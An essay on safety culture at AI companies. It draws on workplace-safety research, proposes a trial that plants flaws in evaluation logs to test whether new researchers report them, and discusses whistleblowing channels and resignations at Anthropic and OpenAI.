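Much of what these studies found may not apply to AI researchers. A roofer who clips on her harness mainly protects herself, and her foreman can see from the ground whether she has done it. Neither is true of the researcher with the faulty log. The ethics lesson for soldiers in Iraq is a closer match because it concerned the treatment of strangers, but its results rely on soldiers' self-reports. The subject also remains unsettled despite the many studies. In *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace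 Safety?*, Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) gathered 666 effects from 157 studies but wrote that organizational research had not yet critically examined how far safety training affects outcomes.

### What AI safety courses can count

Several organizations now teach AI safety to people who want to enter the field, through online courses or mentored research fellowships. Organizers can most easily measure how many participants finish, how highly they rate the course, and how many later work on safety. We know of no trial that admitted applicants at random and then observed how they handled a faulty result.

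Ratings mostly measure whether people enjoyed the course. Tests before and after it would be useful for measuring learning, but workplace evidence suggests that training improves knowledge far more than voluntary action. Job placements reflect a serious commitment, but people who apply for a safety fellowship already want to work on safety, so some may have taken those jobs anyway. Suppose that 70 of 100 fellows have safety jobs two years later, as do 50 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place. The organizer can then credit the fellowship with about 20 of the 70 placements. It can make this comparison only if it keeps in touch with people it turned down.

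Even a well-measured effect on careers would not show whether training changes conduct. Someone can join a safety team because of a course and then run the team's evaluations carelessly. A good course might also persuade a few participants that they are unsuited to the work, which would lower the placement figure but could be better for everyone.

### A trial that could settle it

An AI company could test conduct directly because it controls both the induction and the logs. It would first ask every new researcher for permission to plant harmless flaws in evaluations they work on over the next two years, without telling them when or where. Researchers who declined would take the same induction, but the company would plant no flaws in their work.

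The company would then assign whole start groups at random to one of two programmes of equal length. One might be a common course built around old evaluations that went wrong. In the other, newcomers would write down what would make them stop a project and defend it to colleagues. Randomizing individuals would be more efficient, but people who start on the same day spend time together and would soon share what they learned in each programme.

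The study would plant flaws at one, six and eighteen months, each in a log that the researcher would come across but had no instruction to check. Some flaws should resemble cases from the common course. Others should be new to everyone, because the second programme is supposed to do better on new ones. No two colleagues should get the same flaw in the same month, because the first to report it would spoil the test for the rest. A small team outside the project would keep a list of the flaws and remove every one before anyone used the score for a real decision.

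The main result would be the share of researchers in each programme who told anyone about the flaw within a week. The company should also count reports of faults that don't exist, because otherwise a programme that taught people to flag everything would look successful. Managers should never see individual results, because that would turn the study into a secret performance review, which people would be right to resent.

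This design covers most of the tests of commitment described at the start, but imperfectly. A researcher who knows that flaws may appear has some reason to think she is being watched, which will probably raise reporting in both programmes and could hide part of the difference between them. A long and uncertain period reduces this effect, since few people stay alert for two years because of a form they signed in their first week.

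A tie could mean that both programmes work or that neither does. To tell these apart, the company could give a third set of start groups no safety induction until just after the first flaw. If those groups reported as many flaws in the first month as everyone else, supporters of selection would have a strong case, and a stronger one if hiring interview scores predicted who reported. The trial would reveal little about long formation, because no company can compress it into a programme of a few weeks.

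### How many researchers it would take

Suppose that 50% of researchers report the flaw after one programme and 65% after the other. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard approximation for the number of people in each programme is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

Here 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. The fraction is the variance of individual results divided by the square of the difference the company hopes to find. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 170.

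That figure is valid only if researchers are independent, but members of a start group share a teacher and talk to one another. Correcting for this means multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of the group and ρ measures how similarly its members behave. With groups of twelve and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.55.

| Similarity within start groups of twelve | People per programme | Start groups per programme |
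|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = 0) | 170 | 15 |
| Slight (ρ = 0.05) | 264 | 22 |
| Moderate (ρ = 0.10) | 357 | 30 |

Nobody knows the value of ρ for a research lab, so the company would have to estimate it from its first few groups. People will also leave, and if a fifth go before the eighteen-month flaw, the company would need 330 people instead of 264. Adding the third set of groups, with the delayed induction, would increase that number by about half.

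A difference of 15 points may be optimistic, because the oath for future managers, which produced a drop of that size, came immediately before the game. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 390 people per programme, even without the correction for groups. A lab with 60 people in each programme could reliably detect only a jump from 50% to 75%, so a disappointing result would not show that training does nothing.

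A company that hired 100 researchers a year would need more than five years to enrol 264 people in each of the two programmes, and by then its evaluations would look nothing like the ones in the course. Four companies hiring at that rate could do it in about sixteen months. They would have to agree on the two programmes, the kinds of flaw and what counts as a report, and each would have to let the others see how often its own researchers kept quiet.

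## Whether commitment survives daily work

Suppose a company runs this trial, and most of the trained researchers report the first flaw a month after they start. By the time they encounter the last flaw, in their eighteenth month, they will have worked under several managers and faced many deadlines. Some will have stopped opening logs without deciding to. Doctors' habits seem to weaken in workplaces that don't support them, even after years of residency, and induction lasts only two weeks. The second question is whether good onboarding is enough, or whether managers, deadlines and pay soon undo its effects.

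People tend to become less careful over time because they rarely see a benefit from taking care. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, used this idea to explain why factory workers neglect even their own protection. Taking care slows people down immediately, and its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Shortcuts save time and usually cause no harm, so people learn to keep taking them. A researcher who reads fifty logs and finds nothing wrong has spent hours on it while her colleagues did work their manager noticed. Unless somebody values her checking too, she may stop doing it, even if her concern is sincere.

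### How a team learns what comes first

*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) describes how a team forms its safety climate, the shared view of how much safety really counts. Nearly every company says that safety comes first, so workers learn little from hearing it. They pay most attention when safety and output conflict, because a supervisor then has to choose. If the supervisor favours output across a variety of situations, workers conclude that output has priority and behave accordingly.

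In her first month, a new researcher might see her manager delay a minor release to repeat a test. In her third month, he tells someone to fix a doubtful score "in the next version", and in her fifth he postpones another fix the same way. By then she has a fairly good idea of what he will say about a faulty log, whatever her induction course told her.

Teams in the same company can learn different lessons about safety. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) found that an organization's safety climate affected safety behaviour entirely through the climate of the work group. That climate varied between groups because supervisors had some freedom in applying formal procedures. If the same is true of AI companies, a chief executive's fortnightly talk about safety will change how a researcher treats her logs mainly to the extent that her own manager acts on it.

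### Climate compared with character

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies to compare the influence of people's surroundings with that of their personal traits. The table shows some of the correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement. Safety motivation is willingness to put effort into working safely, and job attitudes are job satisfaction and organizational commitment.

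| Factor | Safe behaviour | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | .61 | −.11 (not significant) |
| Safety motivation | .57 | – |
| Safety climate, as the group sees it | .51 | −.39 |
| Safety climate, as one person sees it | .49 | −.14 |
| Work pressure on the group | −.35 | .33 |
| Job attitudes | .25 | −.17 |
| Conscientiousness | .18 | −.26 |

A lab that hired only for conscientiousness would be relying on a weak predictor of safe behaviour. Supporters of selection can answer that they want people who are motivated to work safely, and that motivation predicts safe behaviour slightly better than climate does. But Christian and colleagues treat motivation as partly a product of climate. If they are right, a lab can hire a motivated researcher and then put her in a team that makes her less motivated. Job attitudes predict safe behaviour only modestly, which is another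 reason not to mistake loyalty for safety commitment.

Climate also seemed to matter more for voluntary acts, which in this analysis included speaking up and whistle-blowing, than for required ones. Individuals' views of the climate correlated at .59 with voluntary acts and .48 with required ones, although the margins of error overlap.

These figures can't show that climate causes safe behaviour, because most of the studies measured everything at about the same time and people usually rated their own conduct. A team that has had a lucky year may also rate its climate generously. Injury records may be incomplete. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2016) cites an American government audit suggesting that workers leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. A lab that counted reported faults could be misled in the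 same way, because the count might fall as people became more afraid to report them.

### What happens when supervisors change

Experiments give better evidence of cause. The first, *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), tested weekly feedback to supervisors on how often they discussed safety with their workers. The feedback came from interviews in which workers described their most recent exchange with the supervisor. Section managers also saw the results and told the supervisors that safety was a priority. The share of exchanges about safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell in the 18 groups whose supervisors got feedback and stayed the same in 18 others.

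Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method for three months in three factories, with observers recording what workers did. In the refining section of an oil plant, safety-related exchanges rose from about 35% to 70% by the end of a four-month follow-up, and unsafe behaviour fell from about 20% to almost zero. At a dairy plant, safety-related exchanges rose from 15% to nearly 50%, but unsafe behaviour levelled off at nearly 30%.

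The dairy workers took longest to stop jamming doors open. The rule against it took the most effort to follow, because closing a door meant stopping a cart or forklift twice, many times a day. Delaying a launch by three days is a far greater nuisance than closing a door, so a manager who mentions accuracy now and then may get people to check their settings but not to ask for the delay.

Unlike these three factories, Zohar and Polachek's experiment, in a metal factory with 364 workers in 26 teams, had a comparison group. They randomly assigned thirteen supervisors to receive feedback and thirteen to the comparison group. Researchers telephoned workers during the day and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to be to their supervisor when they last spoke. Supervisors in the feedback group saw their own team's average ratings in two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six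 weeks apart, and set themselves goals. The comparison group got no feedback until the study ended.

| Average rating | Supervisors with feedback | Supervisors without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety to the supervisor (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance of speed to the supervisor (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' own reports of safe behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
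| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The first two rows compare two rounds of telephone calls, and the others compare results from before and after the programme. The audit is the most convincing evidence, because the inspectors didn't know which supervisors had received feedback. Workers' reports of their own behaviour improved in both groups, perhaps because the calls reminded everyone about safety.

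This is good evidence that supervisors can change conduct, and the method is easy to deliver, since graduate students ran the sessions after about an hour's training. But the study covered only one factory, and the last measurements came six to eight weeks after the programme. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) lists only eight such experiments, three of them led by Zohar. The factory's hazards were also easier to see than a wrong setting in an evaluation, and a manager who doesn't understand evaluations can't ask useful questions about them.

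The workers in the metal factory had been there for 9.3 years on average. If two short conversations with a supervisor can change how such experienced workers do their jobs, a careless manager can probably undo a two-week induction. New workers may be even easier to influence because they have fewer habits and less idea of what is normal. None of the experiments tested newcomers separately, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

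A lab could adapt the telephone calls by messaging researchers at random times to ask how much accuracy seemed to matter to their manager in their last conversation, and how much the launch date did. Each manager would see only their own team's average. A lab with thirty managers could give half of them their results first and see whether those managers' teams found more planted faults than the other teams.

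### One engineer, two reactions

Software engineers with ethical concerns are a closer comparison to AI researchers than dairy workers are. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 of these engineers and interviewed 21. The respondents had been writing code for 17 years on average, long enough to have worked under many deadlines since any early training.

One interviewee noticed a problem in software that simulated construction cranes. Several well-publicized crane accidents had made everyone nervous, so the company welcomed his report, investigated, and traced the problem to a data-entry error. On another project, he had to round down the map coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested that the program return "maybe" for houses near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire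 him if he didn't do the work, and he decided to quit.

He raised a concern both times, so the difference was in how other people responded. He told the researchers that the second experience made him cynical, and that he then tried not to get too involved in new jobs so he could leave more easily if someone asked him to do something unethical. A lab that hired him afterwards would get an engineer who had twice raised concerns but was now wary of committing to the job.

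Others in the study used quieter methods. A researcher worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to drop a facial recognition system by pointing out that the team was too small to build it. Some engineers asked for another project, and some deliberately did poor work. When an engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told his manager to write him up or fire him, the company reconsidered.

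Engineers who didn't act often mentioned money, dependants or a visa tied to the job. Hostile managers put people off, but so did friendly ones, since it is awkward to accuse a pleasant boss of doing harm. Companies tended to accept concerns that suited their commercial interests. A wrong answer-length setting should be one of the easier things to raise because it is a bug, but fixing it two days before a launch conflicts with what the company wants most.

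Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their study can't show how common any of this is. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 surveyed developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and about 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. Many developers evidently keep their values and do the work anyway, which is consistent with Kelman's theory.

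### Anthropic's year of growth

Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees in August 2026, according to Fore. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number at 3,500, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 5,000 by late November. *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee had been there for about nine months. This is an outsider's estimate, but if it is roughly right, half the staff arrived after about February.

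That same month, Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training without adequate safety measures. An employee who had joined earlier could see the company give up a promise that had become hard to keep, and workers judge a company's priorities by such choices. She could also accept the company's reasons for the change. A researcher who joined in June never worked under the pledge and will judge Anthropic mainly by what her manager does.

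Pay is another pressure. According to Fore, Amodei worries about money's effect on keeping committed people as well as on hiring them. Early on, the company tried to weaken this motive. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity, as all the founders had. This is one former employee's memory of 2022 or 2023, and he says he is giving the gist of conversations.

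Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports critics' view that being a public company will test Anthropic's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. Employees can now look up what their shares are worth, but a three-day delay to one launch would rarely move the price much. We suspect reviews, promotions and new grants of shares affect daily work more than the share price does, because a manager can influence all of them.

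Three former Anthropic employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson responded that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety and remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". On the day the company went public, Daniela Amodei said that its safety-first culture was largely what set it apart from other technology companies. Neither side gave figures on what staff do. Growth, high pay and a changed policy are good reasons to check whether commitment has fallen, but they don't prove that it has.

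### OpenAI's dispute over resources

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its work into other groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it.

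What a newcomer learns from such a dispute depends on what happened next. OpenAI has since signed the White House Accord, whose December deadlines cover safety teams and auditors but set no share of computing power or staff for safety. In March, Olson (2026) argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that spending on safety roles still looked tiny beside spending on more powerful systems. The column relies on a rough estimate of staffing, and counting job titles misses researchers who check evaluations as part of another job. How OpenAI responds when a new researcher asks for three more days of computing time would be better evidence of its current priorities than anything that happened in 2024.

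### Whether newcomers can set the tone

Supporters of onboarding have a good reply, which is that climate is a shared view and the people who share it may be mostly new. In a team of eight at a company where half the staff arrived within nine months, about four will be recent recruits. If all four learned in their first two weeks to open the logs, a manager who discourages it will have to argue with half the team. Some of these recruits will be managers within a year or two, and the next cohort will learn from their choices. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that Amodei's essays, memos and talks have established "a constellation of beliefs" at Anthropic, so a company may be able to instil shared beliefs on this scale.

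We find the argument plausible for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but weak for one that adds a few people to each established team. Even at Anthropic, when four newcomers agree with one another, their managers still write the reviews. The factory experiments suggest that a company should train the managers before the cohort arrives. Nobody seems to have tested whether a well-trained cohort changes its managers.

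Repeated staff surveys could help if they record when each person joined. The question should be about conduct, for example, "The last time accuracy and a deadline conflicted in your team, did your manager choose accuracy?" Suppose 80% of staff say yes in the first survey, the company doubles in size, and only 65% say yes in the second. The table shows, with invented numbers, two very different ways this could happen.

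| Second survey | Older staff | New staff | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff work in different conditions | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Conditions have worsened for everyone | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first case, nothing has changed for the older staff, and the company should look at which teams and managers the newcomers got. In the second, a better induction would not address the problem. Later surveys could show whether each cohort's answers fall as it gains experience. A slow decline in one cohort could come from time in the job or from events over the same period, and comparing cohorts can help separate the two. If everyone's answers drop in the same quarter, whether they joined last month or three years ago, the cause is more likely something that happened that quarter.

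Anthropic would need survey answers from before 19 November to judge the effect of going public. It should also survey people as they leave, because if the most worried researchers resign, the average score among those who stay will rise.

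## Whether strong socialization makes staff more or less willing to object

Companies learn a lot from the objections of people who leave, but it would be better to hear them sooner. Suppose the researcher with the faulty log likes the people she joined with, admires her mentor, and thinks her company is the most likely to handle AI responsibly. This loyalty could help her ask for three more days, because she trusts her colleagues to listen and wants the company to deserve its reputation. It could also convince her that such a careful company must already have thought about answer length, or that a delay would only help a worse competitor.

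The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic argument for loyalty in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave or complain, and loyal people have more reason to complain because they are slower to leave. A lab without loyal staff might lose its critics before learning what they thought. But loyalty may also make it harder for researchers to notice problems in the first place.

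### Wrongdoing for the employer's benefit

*Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) studied wrongdoing meant to help the employer. It asked people whether they would, for example, misrepresent the truth to make their organization look good. In two field studies, people who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do such things if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The results did not show that identification alone had this effect.

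AI companies pay their researchers very well, give them shares, and often tell them they were hired for their judgment. A newcomer who feels indebted might return the favour by not looking too hard at a score that suits the company. Umphress and colleagues suggest that such employees may also expect a future reward. If so, part of what looks like devotion is closer to what Kelman calls compliance.

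Later meta-analyses have tended to find a modest positive link between identifying with an employer and doing wrong to help it. Most of the studies they covered asked people what they would do or had done, and few of the employers claimed to be protecting humanity. That claim could make the problem worse, because a researcher who believes it may see helping the company as helping the world.

The psychologist Dominic Packer predicts nearly the opposite. In his account, people who care about a group speak against its norms when they think those norms are harming it, while people who care less disengage. Packer and Alison Chasteen found support for this in *Loyal Deviance* (2010). Members who identified strongly with their group were more willing to express disagreement after thinking about how a norm harmed the group than after thinking about how it harmed individuals.

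The two findings are compatible because people who identify with a group try to help it, and they may do so by hiding a bad result or by exposing it. A lab can influence which of these seems helpful. Newcomers who hear in their first week how a wrong safety score once embarrassed the company will see reporting a problem as loyal, while those who mostly hear how far ahead the competition is will see keeping quiet as loyal.

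### Fairness against loyalty

Reporting a colleague often sets fairness against loyalty. *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) found that people who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. When people described a time they had seen something unethical, those who had reported it wrote more about fairness and less about loyalty than those who had kept quiet.

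People who had just written a short essay on the importance of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people who had written about loyalty. This effect appeared minutes after the essay and may be gone by the following week, so a fairness essay on the first day may do little. But the result gives a lab reason to look at what its induction emphasizes, because a morning spent on how much colleagues can trust one another may leave newcomers less ready to check one another's work.

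The conflict should be milder for the researcher with the faulty log. Nobody cheated, so she would inconvenience her colleagues without accusing any of them. She could even present the delay as loyalty to the people who will rely on the score.

### How newcomers lose their nerve

Many employees keep quiet about much smaller matters. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. The most common reason they gave was fear of being seen negatively. Newcomers have particular reason to worry about this, because a single complaint may be most of what their colleagues know about them.

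In *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson used survey data from more than 10,000 healthcare workers to study psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated. New staff felt safer than colleagues who had been there longer, but they soon lost this confidence and took years to regain it. They lost less of it in departments where their colleagues felt safe.

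These results come from surveys of how hospital staff felt, so they may not predict how AI researchers behave. Still, they suggest that a lab may need to preserve newcomers' courage more than instill it. They also fit the earlier finding that business graduates with structured inductions made fewer changes to their roles. A company that runs anonymous staff surveys, as the EU code suggests, could compare people who joined last month with people who joined last year. If the newer group is much more comfortable raising concerns, the difference probably has more to do with what happens after induction than with the induction itself.

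### The argument about Anthropic

Anthropic is the main test case among AI companies, because its staff are unusually united. In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information describes its employees as perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any model developer's, and reports that some researchers call them "cultish". *The Washington Post* interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos. According to extracts on Slashdot, the *Post* found that the core of this ethos is a belief that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world. One former employee said colleagues reasoned that because they were the responsible ones, "it's responsible to acquire more power". A hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

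The text message may have been a joke, and the word "cult" is not very informative. Whether a researcher can disagree with her colleagues and keep their respect matters more.

Defenders of a strong culture reasonably argue that it can make objecting easier. When everyone already believes that AI could be catastrophic, someone who raises a safety problem doesn't first have to prove that safety matters. The researcher with the faulty log can go straight to discussing the answer-length setting. Amodei's habit of admitting problems in front of the whole company should also make it easier for others to mention theirs.

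The best public evidence for this view came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, resigned with a warning about the whole industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two current employees publicly backed parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so these statements were probably unwelcome to the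 company.

But agreeing that AI is dangerous isn't dissent at Anthropic. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, notes that Amodei also told CNN "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", a day after publishing an essay on how to pace AI development without halting it. In paddo's reading, the two agreed about the problem but not about what to do about it. A harder test would be whether an employee could argue that Anthropic should stop building frontier models, or that OpenAI deserves more trust, and still get promoted.

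A letter from July 2026 comes somewhat closer to that test. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees across the leading labs, including senior researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter challenged how their employers worked, but signing it alongside 1,300 others takes less nerve than telling forty colleagues that their launch should wait. There are no figures on how often Anthropic's staff object to particular decisions or how often they succeed, so neither side can prove its case.

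### Two people who left

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote in his resignation posts that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

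He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead.

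Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the founders were sincere and that the company selects altruistic people. But he argues that people who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

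Zarkesh thinks the same thing happens to individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it "extraordinarily uncomfortable" to consider that their work may be harmful, and a low opinion of competitors lets them avoid that discomfort. His colleagues were intelligent and well-meaning but shared his biases, and he didn't appreciate the extent of "my own motivated reasoning" until he left. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, but did not yet see that its distrust of other companies might be making enemies of important partners.

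His account resembles the pattern that Umphress and colleagues found, except that the behaviour is meant to benefit the world as well as the employer. It describes how a sincere safety commitment could become an excuse. A survey of values would not detect the change, because the researcher would still score highly on concern about AI while finding reasons not to delay a launch.

Zarkesh's account is also one person's recollection. He spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and these groups have shared biases of their own. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that he now considers his earlier attitude to Sam Altman "far too cynical". He may have seen through one group's assumptions, picked up another's, or done some of both. In his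 letter, he also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. So a company with a very strong culture can still make decisions that set it back.

### What a resignation can tell a company

These departures can be read as evidence that the two men's commitment to safety outlasted their loyalty to Anthropic. Both kept arguing about safety after Anthropic could no longer reward them, and Coxon gave up shares to do so, though he still had a financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI equity. If they had internalized the norm, in Kelman's sense, they could well have concluded that it required them to leave.

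The less flattering reading is that the company's internal channels failed. If Zarkesh raised his doubts for a year and got no serious answer, Anthropic needlessly lost a team leader and a useful critic. Choosing between the readings would require knowing what each man said inside the company, to whom, and what happened next. Neither resignation is strong evidence about onboarding, since Anthropic has thousands of staff and people leave for many reasons.

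Both men were also objecting to the company's strategy, and a channel for reporting broken rules is little use for that. Coxon had seen no compromise that he could report. An AI company that wants its leaders to hear such objections before the press does needs a separate channel for them. It could, for instance, invite staff once a year to write the strongest case against its strategy and have the chief executive answer it in writing.

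Exit interviewers should ask when a person first had the doubt that led them to leave, and whom they told. If most of those leaving never told anyone, newcomers probably aren't learning how to object. If most told a manager and heard nothing back, more training for newcomers would be a waste of time.

### Where to take a concern

Anthropic has formal channels for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the version of the whistleblowing policy that the company published in December 2025. Staff could report anonymously through an outside platform. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to the company's president if they concerned Kaplan. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the system worked. AIWI, which campaigns for such policies,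 calls this promise a first for a frontier AI company.

Under the February 2026 version, someone with a concern can raise it informally with the responsible people, make a formal report or use an anonymous hotline. The board receives updates every quarter. The informal route is probably the most useful for reporting an incorrect answer-length setting, because a newcomer may not know whether it counts as a breach. The updates could also help, as long as directors ask about quarters with no reports as well as quarters with many.

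Other companies had published less when AIWI compared them in December 2025. OpenAI had released its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a series of scandals. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. Applicants and outside experts can't check an unpublished policy, even if it is a good one.

AIWI also cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards people who report financial wrongdoing. In 2021, 75% of successful cases came from people who had first reported inside their organization, and such people account for 95% of the retaliation cases the commission has documented. If both figures described the same group, reporting internally first would multiply the risk of retaliation by:

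(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The figures describe different groups, so the true figure could be well off. Part of any gap is unavoidable, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. But a company that tells newcomers to raise concerns internally is asking them to take a risk, and it should explain how it will protect them.

Anonymity would give the researcher with the faulty log little protection. Nobody else had a reason to open the logs, so her team would guess within minutes who had reported the setting. Even with a hotline, her protection would depend on how her manager reacts.

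OpenAI's former exit agreements show how a company can silence the people newcomers might learn the most from. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back any such shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements, and said that July that it would stop. While such an agreement is in force, a new researcher may hear only from people who stayed, and conclude that nobody left over safety.

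### Practising an objection

Telling people to speak up doesn't seem to be enough. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took it beforehand did not challenge their colleagues significantly more than those who hadn't yet taken it. They were experienced doctors with settled habits, so newcomers might respond better, but a lab should be wary of any course that only teaches a technique.

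The ethics lesson in Iraq, which soldiers heard from their own leaders, had more promising results, though there was no control group. A lab could adapt this approach by having each newcomer rehearse an objection with her own manager. She would explain that a score may be wrong and ask for three days to check it. The manager would practise answering, which is at least as important, and would have to say whether the answer would be the same in launch week.

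In their first month, newcomers could also use the real reporting channel to raise a genuine doubt about an evaluation, however small, and get a reply from the person who would handle a serious one. They would learn where reports go and whether anyone reads them. No trial seems to have tested this, but it would take perhaps an hour per person and might slow the loss of confidence that Bransby and colleagues found.

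Meeting someone whose objection changed a decision may also help by showing newcomers that they would have an ally. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after everyone else in the room had deliberately given the same wrong answer. When one other person answered correctly, people went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Judging lines among strangers is very different from delaying a launch, but the result suggests that a single ally can make a large difference. Newcomers should also meet someone who objected, lost the argument and is still doing well. Otherwise they may conclude that an objection is safe only if it turns out to be right.

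Zarkesh urges his former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company. A lab could tell each newcomer plainly which subjects are confidential and introduce her to a researcher elsewhere. She could still ask in general terms how other labs check their evaluations, and an outsider would be more likely to notice an odd assumption that all her colleagues share.

A company could test these practices by varying how disruptive the planted flaws in the trial would be to fix. Some would take five minutes, while others would appear to require delaying a launch, until the team running the trial stepped in. Suppose 70% of researchers reported the flaws that were quick to fix and 40% reported those that seemed to require a delay. Most researchers would evidently know how to spot and report a problem, and the 30-point gap would measure how far pressure discouraged reporting. A programme that taught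 people to object should shrink that gap, while one that mainly taught them to love the company might widen it.
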